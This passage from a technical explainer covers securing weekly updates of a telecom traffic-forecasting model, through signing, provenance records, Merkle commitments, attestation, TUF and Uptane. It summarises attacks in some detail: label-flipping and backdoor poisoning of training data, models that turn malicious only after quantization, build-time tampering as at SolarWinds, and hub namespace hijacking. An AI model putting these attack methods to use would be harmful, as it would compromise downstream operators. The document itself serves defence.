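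A stolen Sigstore key is almost useless once its certificate has expired. A stolen account is more dangerous, because the thief can use it to request new certificates. For an automated job on GitHub, the identity is the address of the workflow file and its branch, so anyone who can change that file on that branch can sign as the supplier. Every such signature appears in the log, but the supplier has to check the log to notice a false one. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and was still developing a tool for this when it released version 1.1.1. Even a prompt warning may come after the operator has installed the false update.

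| | Long-lived key | Organisation's certificate authority | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing to create, but someone has to guard it for years | Staff and equipment to run the authority; little extra if the company already has one | The public service is free; a private one needs its own servers; someone has to watch the log |
| After theft of the signing key | The thief can sign until every consumer drops the key | The thief can sign until the certificate expires or consumers learn of its revocation | The thief has only minutes |
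| After theft of the account that signs | The thief can sign while the access lasts, with no public record | The same | The thief can sign while the access lasts, and the log shows it |
| Signing without internet | Yes | Yes | Only with a private Sigstore service on the local network |
| Verifying without internet | Yes | Yes, but news of revocations has to reach the machine | Yes, if the machine already has Sigstore's public keys |

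Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* confirms that consumers can verify signatures offline. A machine that verifies offline still needs occasional updates because Sigstore sometimes replaces its keys.

The public log also shows who signed and when, so a competitor could track how often the supplier releases a model. A private service avoids this, but outsiders can then no longer look for false entries.

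Sigstore recommends its own service as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. This makes sense for public models, whose users have no other relationship with the producer. The cell forecaster has one supplier and one customer, who already have a contract and can exchange a root certificate in person. For them, a certificate authority with its signing keys in hardware would probably be simpler, and the forecasting servers would never need to connect to the internet.

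### Who signs models today

The OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing program on 4 April 2025, after about a year of work with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Version 1.1.0 added support for hardware keys and private Sigstore services. Version 1.1.1 came out on 10 October 2025 to fix an error in the default signing settings, and was still the latest release in May 2026. The package listing labels it alpha software, although the change notes call version 1.0 the first stable release.

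Red Hat maintains a separate version with more features. Its documentation, securesign's *Model Transparency*, describes how to sign models packaged as container images, a format many companies already use to distribute software. Users can also check that the files in a local folder match a signed image.

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in the NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. Sigstore gives July 2025 as the start of model signing there. The March date is plausible because version 1.0.1 added support for experimental signatures already in use on production systems, though the notes do not name those systems. The commitment covers NVIDIA's own models, so others in the catalogue may be unsigned.

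Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on the large public hubs Kaggle and Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its producer had trained. Sigstore designed its program so that hubs could verify signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page. But *Conjunctive Poisoning* noted that signing of whole bundles was still rare on public sites in 2026. Producers can upload model.sig like any other file without waiting for the hubs, but the consumer then has to find out independently which identity should have signed.

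OMS does not yet appear to support signatures that resist quantum computers. The documentation for the OMS program lists only elliptic-curve keys, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one and forge signatures. Google aims to move to resistant algorithms by 2029, according to transparency.dev. Other parts of Sigstore are further along than OMS. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes making the choice of algorithm configurable and implementing two resistant algorithms, ML-DSA and LMS. The new signatures are much larger, though the difference is negligible for a model of several gigabytes. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) gives 3,309 bytes for one version of ML-DSA, against about 70 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

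### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, the operator knows that someone who controlled the supplier's key or account signed this exact list of files, and that the files on disk matched the list when the program read them. With Sigstore, the operator also knows when the signer recorded the signature.

The signature does not prove that the supplier used the key. It also does not show that the files are the ones the training job produced, so CoSAI suggests signing them when training ends and again at publication to reveal any change in between. The operator also cannot tell from the signature whether a newer version exists, whether someone has changed the files since the check, or what data the supplier used.

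A signature protects only against changes made after the producer signs, and it cannot reveal poisoned training data. The benefits of signing are sometimes described as broader than this. Google (2025) shows several points at which an attacker could compromise a model and states that signing could prevent most of these attacks, but that depends on when the producer signs. Red Hat lists the prevention of model and dataset poisoning among the benefits.

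CoSAI is more careful on this point, stating that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when a model fails. This does not follow. If the forecaster switched off equipment that a match crowd needed, the signature would be good evidence that the faulty model came from the supplier.

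## Recording how the update was made

The operator can tell from the supplier's signature who released Friday's forecaster, but learns nothing about the traffic records and training program used to make it. The signature covers only integrity, one of CoSAI's three kinds of claim, so the supplier has to add provenance and property claims.

Different parties can sign different claims about the update. The operator's collection service can sign the claims about the traffic records, the supplier's training platform those about the training run, and the operator's test team those about the score. Then an attacker who controls only the training platform cannot change what the collection service signed.

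CoSAI describes three maturity levels for producers and consumers. At the first level, the producer signs the finished model as a sealed package. At the second, its signatures also link the model to the earlier models and datasets it depends on. At the third, the producer supplies structured records of how it made the model, and the consumer's software automatically checks them against a policy.

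Business partners will often be at different levels, so CoSAI recommends falling back on whatever partial checks are possible. An attacker could exploit this by deleting an update's provenance records so that the update seems to come from a first-level supplier. The operator's admission policy should therefore set a minimum level for each supplier.

### A record of one weekly retraining

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an OpenSSF framework that includes a standard provenance record for software builds. The record is an in-toto statement, like the manifest in a model signature. If the supplier treats training as a build, this week's record might contain the following, with invented digests:

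| Field | This week's content | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Output digest a86e… | It matches the root digest in the model's signature |
| buildType | Weekly retraining procedure, version 3 | The two companies agreed on this procedure |
| externalParameters | Code branch "release"; traffic from weeks 32 to 35 | There are no unexpected settings |
| resolvedDependencies (data) | Dataset digest 5e07… | The collection service signed the same digest |
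| resolvedDependencies (code) | Code version c41b… | Someone reviewed this version |
| resolvedDependencies (parent model) | Model digest 7d20… | This is last week's forecaster, and nobody has withdrawn it |
| builder.id | The supplier's release training platform | The policy accepts this platform with this signer |
| metadata | Run number, start time and finish time | The times fit the weekly schedule |

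The external parameters come from whoever starts the run, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires consumers to check them. It also advises consumers to reject any parameter they do not recognise. The supplier can keep the number of external parameters small by storing most settings with the training code, where the code digest covers them.

Consumers must also check which signer vouches for which platform. Otherwise, a valid signature from a developer's test platform could pass for one from the release platform.

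The list of dependencies may be incomplete. Even SLSA's highest build level requires only a best effort at completeness, so a library that the job downloaded during training might not appear. Such omissions are less likely if the job has no internet access.

### How hard the record is to forge

SLSA's *Build* track has four levels, starting with L0, which has no requirements. L1 requires a provenance record, but the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It mainly helps catch mistakes, such as training from a code version that is not in the repository.

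At L2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so an engineer can no longer write it by hand. The consumer checks the signature, which reveals any later change to the model. But malicious code in the training job might still reach the platform's signing key and use it to sign a false record.

L3 requires the platform to keep that key away from user-defined steps and to prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project. Malicious code in the forecaster's training job could still ruin the model, but it could not sign a record attributing the model to a different program.

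SLSA version 1.2 adds a separate set of levels for managing source code. A supplier could reach the top level for both source code and builds and still train a model on false traffic data.

### Committing to the training data

The dataset digest in the provenance record can be the root of a Merkle tree. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes this for a collection of vehicle recordings. Each leaf of the tree is a digest of one recording's identifier, its label, and the digests of its sound file and of the features computed from it:

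ℓᵢ = H(idᵢ ‖ labelᵢ ‖ soundᵢ ‖ featuresᵢ)

Take four recordings with the labels Car, Truck, Car and Tram. The tree combines their leaves into n₁₂ = H(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂) and n₃₄ = H(ℓ₃ ‖ ℓ₄), and then into the root r = H(n₁₂ ‖ n₃₄). The person who prepared the dataset signs r. Later, an attacker changes the second label from Truck to Car, with this effect on the digests (again invented):

| Value | When signed | After the change |
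|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ (Car) | 18c4… | 18c4… |
| ℓ₂ (Truck, then Car) | b2e9… | 70fa… |
| ℓ₃ (Car) | 5d31… | 5d31… |
| ℓ₄ (Tram) | c806… | c806… |
| n₁₂ | 94ab… | 2f5e… |
| n₃₄ | e177… | e177… |
| r | 5e07… | d3c8… |

The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, finds d3c8… instead of 5e07…, and stops. The attacker cannot sign the new root without the preparer's key.

A single digest of the whole dataset would also reveal the change, but someone who has both versions of the tree can locate it by following the mismatches from the root to ℓ₂. The preparer can also prove that the second recording belongs to the dataset by sending ℓ₁ and n₃₄ with it, without sharing the other recordings.

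### What a few false labels can do

Dahme tested how many false labels an attacker would need. The dataset contained about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% trucks. A small neural network learned to sort the recordings into six classes using spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time.

In the first attack, Dahme relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars and retrained the network. Each number of false labels had three training runs, and the table gives the averages:

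| False labels | Share of dataset | Trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The second attack was meant to create a backdoor. Dahme again relabelled 48 trucks and also drew a trigger, a white square of 12 by 12 pixels, in a corner of their spectrograms. The network then classified 94.87% of trucks as cars, both with and without the square. The false labels alone had caused the misclassifications, so the trigger was unnecessary.

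Overall accuracy hardly changed because it is an average weighted by class size, and trucks are rare. If only the results for trucks get worse, it can fall by at most their share of the test data, or about 2.7 percentage points. The attack is undetectable, as Dahme describes it, only to someone who looks at a single accuracy figure. The paper's comparison of defences lists per-class results as able to catch the first attack but not the second. They would have caught the second too, because the network also failed on trucks without the square. An operator that checks only the forecaster's average error over 1,000 cells could similarly overlook forty bad ones.

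The measurements need repeating. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so Dahme cannot have relabelled 192 of them. After 48 trucks were mislabelled, 134 still had correct labels, so a nearly total failure is surprising. Overall accuracy should also have dropped noticeably, unless the original network already recognised few trucks or the retrained one improved on other vehicles. Dahme acknowledges that the study used one small network and that the low number of trucks partly explains the result.

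Dahme's proposed defence is a pipeline in which every stage signs its output and the next stage verifies it before use. The signatures use the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-DSA, because people may rely on the signed records for a decade or more. The dataset's Merkle root can also go into a public log. Dahme adds statistical monitoring, including alerts on the results for each class.

The paper overstates what cryptographic measures like these can do when it concludes that they are the only reliable defence. If someone falsifies data before the commitment, the false data becomes part of the committed dataset and passes every later check. A compromised annotation company, which Dahme lists as a possible attacker, could sign its own false labels.

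The forecaster has the same weakness. If an intruder lowers the match-evening figures before the collection service signs them, the false figures get a valid root. Signing closer to the source, ideally at the traffic counters, leaves fewer places where this can happen. It also helps investigators trace false figures to the counter or service that signed them.

### Evidence from the training machine

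A provenance record is only as reliable as the machine that produces it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed VAMP, an early system of signed records for datasets, training software and models. The trainer verifies the records of all inputs before training, and a public ledger preserves the order in which the records appeared. But VAMP assumes that every computer involved is secure, including its operating system.

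Remote attestation can replace part of that assumption with evidence from the hardware. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that trains models inside a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even its administrators should not be able to read or change it.

When the environment starts, the hardware computes and signs digests of the firmware and software in it. Another machine can compare these digests with the expected values before training begins. Atlas also computes a digest of each input, which a verification service checks.

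At the end of the run, Atlas signs a record with a key generated inside the environment. The record contains the digests of all inputs and outputs, the state of the system and the operations it carried out. It also contains the digest of each input's record, which links the new model to its history.

These records go into a transparency log based on Sigstore's Rekor. The log also holds the known-good digests of models, datasets and system software. A verifier checks the signatures and digests first, then the hardware evidence. It then follows the links back as far as its policy requires.

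If the supplier rented its training machines from a cloud company, the operator could use Atlas to check that the agreed program ran on the agreed dataset and produced the model with digest a86e…. The operator would not have to trust the cloud company's administrators, but it would still need to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever runs the log. Atlas does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware.

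Spoczynski and colleagues tried the system in two case studies. One fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, and the other fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The system increased training time by less than 8% in all tests, mostly because of the time needed to create the records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

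The paper calls these tests preliminary and reports no attempts to attack the system. It was written by Intel employees, and Intel makes the trusted hardware used in the tests. Support for attesting GPUs, on which most large models train, was still incomplete. The small forecaster could avoid this problem by training on an ordinary processor.

### How SolarWinds signed a backdoor

The attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, shows what can happen when a build machine is not secure. SolarWinds says the attackers entered its development systems on 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). They later installed a program on a build server to check every second whether the server was compiling SolarWinds' Orion product.

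CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program that inserted a backdoor during a software build. The program first compared digests to check that its modified version of one source file fitted the current source code, because a failed build would have made the developers suspicious. It then replaced the original file, waited for the build to finish, and put the original back.

Truesec's *Avoid Supply Chain Attacks Similar to SolarWinds Orion* relays SolarWinds' explanation that the tampering took place before signing. The malicious release therefore had a valid signature, as SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* points out. CoSAI cites SolarWinds as an example of leaked signing keys, but the method CrowdStrike describes did not require a key.

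An attacker could do the same on a training machine by swapping the traffic records while the job reads them and restoring them afterwards. An engineer who inspected the stored records the next day would find nothing wrong. The measures in this section would differ in how well they exposed such a swap:

| Measure | Would it expose the swap? |
|---|---|
| Signature on the finished model | No, because the supplier signs after the swap |
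| SLSA L2 record | Probably not, because the record would list the genuine inputs that the platform fetched before the swap |
| SLSA L3 platform | It would make the swap harder, but an attacker who controls the platform itself could still falsify the record |
| Merkle root of the dataset | Only if the job computes the root from the same bytes it trains on; a check before the swap would pass |
| Remote attestation | Yes, if the malicious program is part of the measured software and the verifier knows the correct measurements |
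| Second training run on an independent machine | Yes, if training is repeatable, because the two models would differ |

SLSA lists SolarWinds as an example of a compromised build process. SignPath, which sells signing services, argues that L3 would have made the attack significantly harder because each build would run in an isolated, temporary environment. A program left on a build server would not normally carry over into that environment.

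The second run is the most direct test, but models are harder to reproduce exactly than ordinary software. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences change the weights and therefore the digest. Unless the supplier fixes the order of operations and every random choice, the digests can differ even when nothing is wrong.

### Following a model through later changes

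Fine-tuning and quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, both give the model a new digest. Suppose that the operator quantizes this week's forecaster for small servers beside the transmitters, while the supplier uses the original as the starting point for next week's training:

| Step | Parent digest | New digest | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, week 35 | 7d20… | a86e… | Supplier's training platform |
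| Quantization for small servers | a86e… | e4b9… | Operator's conversion job |
| Retraining, week 36 | a86e… | 30fc… | Supplier's training platform |

The parent digests connect models that would otherwise look unrelated. VAMP's records contain similar links, which Stokes and colleagues call backpointers. If the supplier discovers in October that the data for week 35 was false, both companies can use the links to find every model that descends from that week's forecaster. They may have to withdraw all of these models, since later training on clean data does not necessarily remove what an earlier version learned from the false data.

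*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed record for quantization. The record contains digests of the original model, the quantized model and the conversion program. For each layer, it gives the largest error and the mean squared error between the old and new weights. An unusually large error could show that someone changed a layer during the conversion.

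These figures do not help against every attack. Sharif also describes models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. If an attacker chooses the full-precision weights so that ordinary rounding produces the malicious behaviour, the errors may look normal, and repeating the conversion would give the expected digest. The operator therefore has to test the quantized model itself, even if the original passed.

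### What a bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as software libraries, datasets and parent models, often with their licences. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the operator can search these inventories to see which of its models used that library.

Sharif objects that two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing an inventory does not prove that it is complete or that the training job used the listed dataset. An entry such as "traffic records, weeks 32 to 35" would look the same even if someone had changed the records. Adding digests to the entries identifies the exact data, so the consumer can compare the entries with a provenance record from the training platform.

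### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide advises organisations to record where their data came from and how it changed, in a signed database that allows additions but no unnoticed edits. It recommends that organisations sign the original data with quantum-resistant signatures and that anyone who revises the data sign the new version. It also advises organisations to check and sign data they obtain from others when it arrives.

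For models from other companies, the guide asks developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier that had not noticed the false match-evening figures could honestly sign such a certificate. The guide prefers databases that only grow, but accepts that organisations may need to delete old data. In that case, the operator could delete the traffic records and keep their digests.

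None of this is legally binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, and CoSAI's paper is not a formal standard.

Sharif's proposal has even less standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif links the proposed records to the EU AI Act's articles on record-keeping and cybersecurity, but this is one author's interpretation and does not create a legal duty to sign provenance records. The operator can create such a duty for its supplier by specifying the required records in their contract.

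## Distributing updates so that old or withdrawn versions are refused

Suppose that version 41 of the cell forecaster underestimates the load around stadiums, and the supplier withdraws it and releases version 42. The signature on version 41 still verifies, so an intruder in the repository could carry out a rollback attack by serving version 41 in place of version 42.

In a freeze attack, an intruder hides newer versions, for example by sending the same old response to every update request. A server running version 41 would then receive no notice of version 42.

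A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases. The signed manifest prevents this within one model, but not across separate packages that have to work together. If version 42 of the model takes traffic in megabytes and an older data-preparation program supplies it in kilobytes, the inputs are a thousand times too large, even though both packages have valid signatures.

None of these attacks requires a stolen key. To refuse them, the operator needs recent signed information about which versions are current.

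### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing this information. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. TUF does not depend on what the files contain, so it can distribute models as well as programs.

The consumer's update program, or client, first downloads small signed files of metadata that describe the available updates. Four roles sign this metadata, each with its own keys:

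| Role | What it signs | Example validity | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | 1 year | Further use of a stolen key after its replacement |
| Targets | The name, size and digest of each file on offer | 30 days | Substitution of a different file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 8 days | Mix-and-match attacks |
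| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot file | 2 days | Freeze attacks that last longer than the timestamp's validity |

Every metadata file also has its own version number. To prevent rollback attacks, the client refuses any metadata file with a lower version number than the copy it already trusts.

TUF lets its users choose the validity periods. *Offline Signing Keys*, a documentation page from the embedded-computer maker Toradex, also suggests 30 days for targets on devices that update over a network. It recommends one to three years for root.

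The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so there can be several targets files. For example, the supplier could let the team that writes the data-preparation program sign only for files in one folder. The snapshot then specifies which version of that team's list belongs with which version of the forecaster's list.

The timestamp has to be renewed so often that a program must sign it automatically, with a key on a connected server. This online key is easier to steal than an offline key, which might be kept in a hardware device in a safe. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives keeping the snapshot key offline as one reason to separate the snapshot from the timestamp. Another is that clients download the timestamp often, so it should be small, whereas the snapshot grows with every delegated role.

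### Offering version 41 again

Assume that the supplier signs a new timestamp at 06:00 every day. The metadata changes as follows when the supplier withdraws version 41:

| Metadata | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Number 57, lists version 41 | Number 58, lists version 42 |
| Snapshot | Number 61, refers to targets 57 | Number 62, refers to targets 58 |
| Timestamp | Number 402, refers to snapshot 61 | Number 403, refers to snapshot 62 |

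A forecasting server installs version 42 on Thursday and stores Thursday's metadata. That night, an intruder who controls the repository tries to get version 41 back onto the server.

The client notes the time and looks for new root metadata. It then works through the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets file, checking the signatures, version number and expiry date of each. It also compares the snapshot's digest with the one in the timestamp. Finally, it downloads the model, stopping if the file exceeds the listed size, and compares the digest. Whichever old files the intruder serves, one of these checks fails:

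| What the intruder serves | Why the client refuses it |
|---|---|
| Version 41 under the name of version 42 | Its digest is not the one in targets 58 |
| Targets 57, which lists version 41 | Snapshot 62 requires targets 58 |
| Snapshot 61 with targets 57 | Timestamp 403 requires snapshot 62 |
| Timestamp 402 with all the metadata from Wednesday | 402 is lower than 403, which the client already trusts |

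The intruder's best attempt uses the Wednesday metadata, because every signature in it is valid and timestamp 402 does not expire until Friday at 06:00. The client refuses this metadata only because it has already stored timestamp 403.

A server that was switched off on Thursday has no record of timestamp 403. If the intruder sends it timestamp 402 again, the server finds nothing new and keeps running version 41. A newly installed server with no record of 403 would accept version 41 as current. Both attacks work only until timestamp 402 expires, so a shorter validity period gives the intruder less time.

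The order of the checks can undermine this limit. In the April 2024 text of the TUF specification, a client that receives the timestamp it already has ends the update without an error, before checking the expiry date. A client that followed this literally could receive timestamp 402 for months without raising an alarm. The specification also forbids clients to trust expired files, so the client should check the expiry date of its stored timestamp even when nothing new arrives.

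An expired timestamp does not stop a model that is already running. TUF reports the expiry and leaves the response to the operator's software. For the cell forecaster, a safe response would be to keep all radio equipment switched on until the client receives a valid timestamp.

### Stolen keys and signing thresholds

TUF can require several signatures on the same metadata. Suppose three of the supplier's employees each hold one targets key, and the root metadata requires signatures from two of them. A thief with one key cannot produce a list that clients accept, even by signing it twice, because clients count each key once. If one employee loses a key, the supplier can still release models.

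A thief with two keys can sign a list that names any file as the current forecaster, but also needs a signed snapshot and timestamp that refer to that list. If the supplier keeps the snapshot and timestamp keys on the repository server, a thief who breaks into the server can use them, and every client will install the false model.

The theft of two root keys, under the same two-of-three rule, is worse still because the attackers can publish new root metadata that replaces the keys of all four roles, locking out the supplier. According to TUF's guidance, the affected machines should then be assumed to be under the attackers' control, and safe recovery is nearly impossible.

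If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least two out of three being stolen would be about 0.03%. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys*, the documentation for a program that runs TUF repositories, gives an example with five root keys and a threshold of two. The extra keys make it easier to find two people who can sign, but they raise the chance of at least two being stolen to about 0.1%. Both figures are far too low if the keys are in the same safe.

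If someone steals one root key, the holders of the remaining keys can revoke it. Suppose version 7 of the root metadata lists keys A, B and C, and A is stolen. The holders of B and C sign version 8, which replaces A with a new key, D. A client accepts version 8 only if the file has enough signatures under the rules of both versions, and the signatures from B and C satisfy both. A server that was offline while several new versions were released downloads each one in order and applies the same test.

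The timestamp usually has only one key, so its theft is more likely. An intruder who had that key and controlled the repository could keep issuing fresh timestamps for snapshot 61. Servers that had missed the withdrawal would then stay on version 41 until snapshot 61 expired, at most eight days after the supplier signed it. If the intruder also had the snapshot key, the limit would be the targets file's 30-day lifetime.

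The intruder could also sign a timestamp numbered 1,000,000, so that clients reject the genuine timestamp, numbered 404, as too old. TUF's term for this is a fast-forward attack. To recover, the supplier publishes root metadata with a new timestamp key, and clients then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot.

### Choosing versions for many sites

TUF gives every client the same list. This is enough for a few central forecasting servers, but the operator also runs compressed copies of the forecaster on small servers beside the transmitters. The operator may want to send version 42 to ten sites this week and to the rest later, or send a different file to older hardware.

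Carmakers have a similar problem, because a car contains many small computers and the set varies between car models. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier security systems could either customise updates for each vehicle on demand or withstand a break-in at the repository, but not both. Customisation requires online keys, which an intruder can use.

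Uptane extends TUF with a second repository. The image repository lists all available files and keeps its most important keys offline. The director repository decides which device gets which file and signs its instructions with online keys. For the operator, an update would work like this:

1. A site server sends the director a signed report of the files it is running.
2. The director compares the report with its inventory and chooses a version for that site.
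3. The director signs new metadata that names the chosen file.
4. The server looks up the same file in the image repository's metadata.
5. It installs the file only if the size and digests match in both.

The operator could run the director while the supplier signs for the image repository. An intruder who took over the director could choose among the supplier's models but not add one.

Version 41 would be among the choices if the image repository still listed it. Uptane therefore recommends a release counter, a number that the supplier increases with new versions and that must match in both repositories. A server with version 42 refuses a file with a lower counter, even if the director orders it. A server still running version 40 would accept version 41, so the supplier must also remove version 41 from the image repository's list. The counter also blocks deliberate returns to older models,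 unless the supplier re-signs them with a higher counter.

After a withdrawal, the operator can use the site reports to see which sites still run version 41. The reports are less reliable if an attacker has a site's key, since the attacker can sign false ones.

Uptane also allows partial verification for car computers that are too weak to check both repositories. These computers check only the director's targets metadata, so anyone who steals the key that signs it could install anything on them. Site servers that can run a forecasting model should have enough computing power for full verification, so the operator has no reason to allow partial verification.

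Recovery is harder to transfer from cars to network sites. After the theft of an image repository key, Uptane's deployment guide recommends updating affected vehicles by hand, for example at a dealership, because a compromised device is difficult to update remotely without trusted hardware. A network operator would have to send engineers to its sites instead. One engineer visiting four sites a day would need 250 working days to cover 1,000 sites, which makes hardware for remote attestation attractive.

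The Uptane standard mentions medical devices and aerial vehicles as other possible uses, but not telecommunications. Toradex sells an Uptane-based update service for embedded devices, so the design works outside cars, at least by the vendor's account. For an operator with three central servers and one model, a second repository and an inventory would probably be more work than they are worth.

### Names that can point to something else

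Many pipelines fetch a model by a name or tag, such as "latest" or "cell-forecast-v41". Whoever controls the repository can attach that name or tag to different files at any time, and the name can also pass to a new owner.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that someone else can register an account name after its owner deletes the account. That person can then recreate the old model's address and upload a malicious model there. Programs that still use the address will download the malicious model.

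*Model Namespace Reuse*, a September 2025 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this attack for deleted models and models that have moved to another account. The team found that cloud providers' model catalogues were also at risk because they may fetch models by name. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers demonstrated the attack on products from both companies. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, but wrote that it remained a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone.

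Pinning prevents the substitution. The consumer stores the digest of the model it approved and refuses any model under that name with a different digest. On Hugging Face, where each model is a Git repository, the consumer can instead pin a commit (a saved state of the files) by its identifier. If a new owner takes over the name, the pinned commit is missing and the download fails. The consumer should therefore keep its own copy of any model it depends on.

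A pin does not indicate when to stop using a model, so a server pinned to the digest of version 41 would keep installing that version after it was withdrawn. TUF's targets file combines the advantages of names and pins by linking each name to a digest through a link that expires unless the supplier signs it again.

### Poor connections and wrong clocks

Short validity periods depend on clients having accurate clocks. According to Uptane's guide, a clock that runs too far ahead makes valid metadata appear expired, so the device cannot update, while a clock that runs too far behind lets an attacker replay expired metadata. The TUF specification still lists support for wrong clocks as an open question.

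The guide recommends getting the time over the Network Time Protocol, with an extension that authenticates the responses. It advises against GPS because attackers often fake the civilian signal. Mobile operators' sites often have GPS receivers to keep the transmitters synchronised, but even at these sites, the servers should use an authenticated time source when checking updates.

A slow connection is less of a problem. A site that is online for ten minutes a week can download that morning's timestamp in that time. A 140 GB language model takes more than six hours to download at 50 megabits per second, but TUF checks all expiry dates against the time the update began, so the metadata cannot expire during the download.

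Short validity periods block updates carried by hand. If an engineer copies version 42 and its metadata to a USB stick on Thursday and reaches an isolated site on Monday, the two-day timestamp has expired. Oster and Wise (2021), in *Offline Updates*, propose separate Uptane metadata for such cases, with its own snapshot and targets files and longer validity periods. The device skips the expiry check on the image repository's ordinary snapshot, because that check would often fail, but it still checks the dates on the offline metadata.

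The drawback is that an old stick works for longer. If the offline metadata is valid for 90 days, a stick with version 41 can install the faulty model for up to 90 days at a site that has not received notice of the withdrawal. A site that has already received a newer offline snapshot, from another stick or over the network, refuses the old stick.

Restarts need a separate rule because zero trust requires the server to repeat its checks at each reload. Otherwise, an isolated site that restarts after a power cut could reject its own model because the timestamp is three days old. The admission policy could require a valid timestamp for installing a model but let the server reload the one it already has for, say, another two weeks. An attacker who cuts the connection could then keep the old version in use for those two extra weeks, so the operator might prefer to do without forecasts and leave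 the equipment on.

The supplier's own signing service can also fail. If it signs metadata daily and the metadata is valid for two days, the supplier has 24 hours to fix a missed renewal before every client starts rejecting the metadata. A service that nobody monitors at weekends needs a longer validity period.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to have mechanisms for distributing updates securely, so that they can fix vulnerabilities promptly. Manufacturers must release available security updates without delay. Where applicable, products must install them automatically by default and let users opt out. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

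The annex does not require TUF or any particular validity period. Its update duties concern vulnerabilities, which the regulation defines as flaws that a cyber threat can exploit. A forecaster's inaccuracy around stadiums might not count as a vulnerability, so the operator's contract should state how quickly the supplier must withdraw a faulty version and sign new metadata.

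## Checking the update where it is loaded

Signatures, provenance records and fresh metadata protect the operator only if its machines refuse to load an update that lacks them. The operator writes these requirements into its admission policy, which the loader applies on the test machine and again on every forecasting server.

### An admission policy for the forecaster

The policy could look like this:

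| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Signer | The supplier's release job, with a certificate from the supplier's own certificate authority |
| Files | The folder contains exactly the files in the signed manifest, with matching digests |
| Formats | Weights in safetensors, configuration in JSON; no pickle files, Python code or archives |
| Provenance | A record from the supplier's release training platform that names a reviewed code version and a parent model still in good standing |
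| Training data | A dataset digest that the operator's collection service has also signed |
| Version | 42 or higher, and listed as current in the update metadata at installation |
| Test result | On forecasting servers only: a pass for this root digest, signed by the operator's test team |

The loader refuses any update that fails a rule. On the test machine, the rules do not require a test result, because the test team has to load a model before testing it.

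The ban on Python code affects the supplier because it has been shipping a loading script with the forecaster. The operator can review that script once and install it as ordinary software, so the weekly update contains only data.

Suppose the supplier sends three updates in three weeks. Version 43 is routine. In the second week the release job breaks down, and an engineer signs version 44 with a personal key to meet the deadline. In the third week the job works again, but a developer has changed a setting, and the job saves the weights of version 45 as a pickle file. The test machine reaches these results:

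| Rule | Version 43 | Version 44 | Version 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Files | Pass | Not checked | Pass |
| Formats | Pass | Not checked | **Fail** |
| Provenance, training data, version | Pass | Not checked | Not checked |
| Decision | Accept for testing | Refuse | Refuse |

Version 44 may be harmless, but the loader cannot tell whether it was signed by an engineer in a hurry or by someone who stole the engineer's key. The supplier has to repair the release job and sign version 44 again. For version 45, it has to save the weights in the right format and sign the new files. The loader logs each refusal with the root digest, the rule that failed and the policy version, so that both companies can see what to fix.

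### Granting an exception

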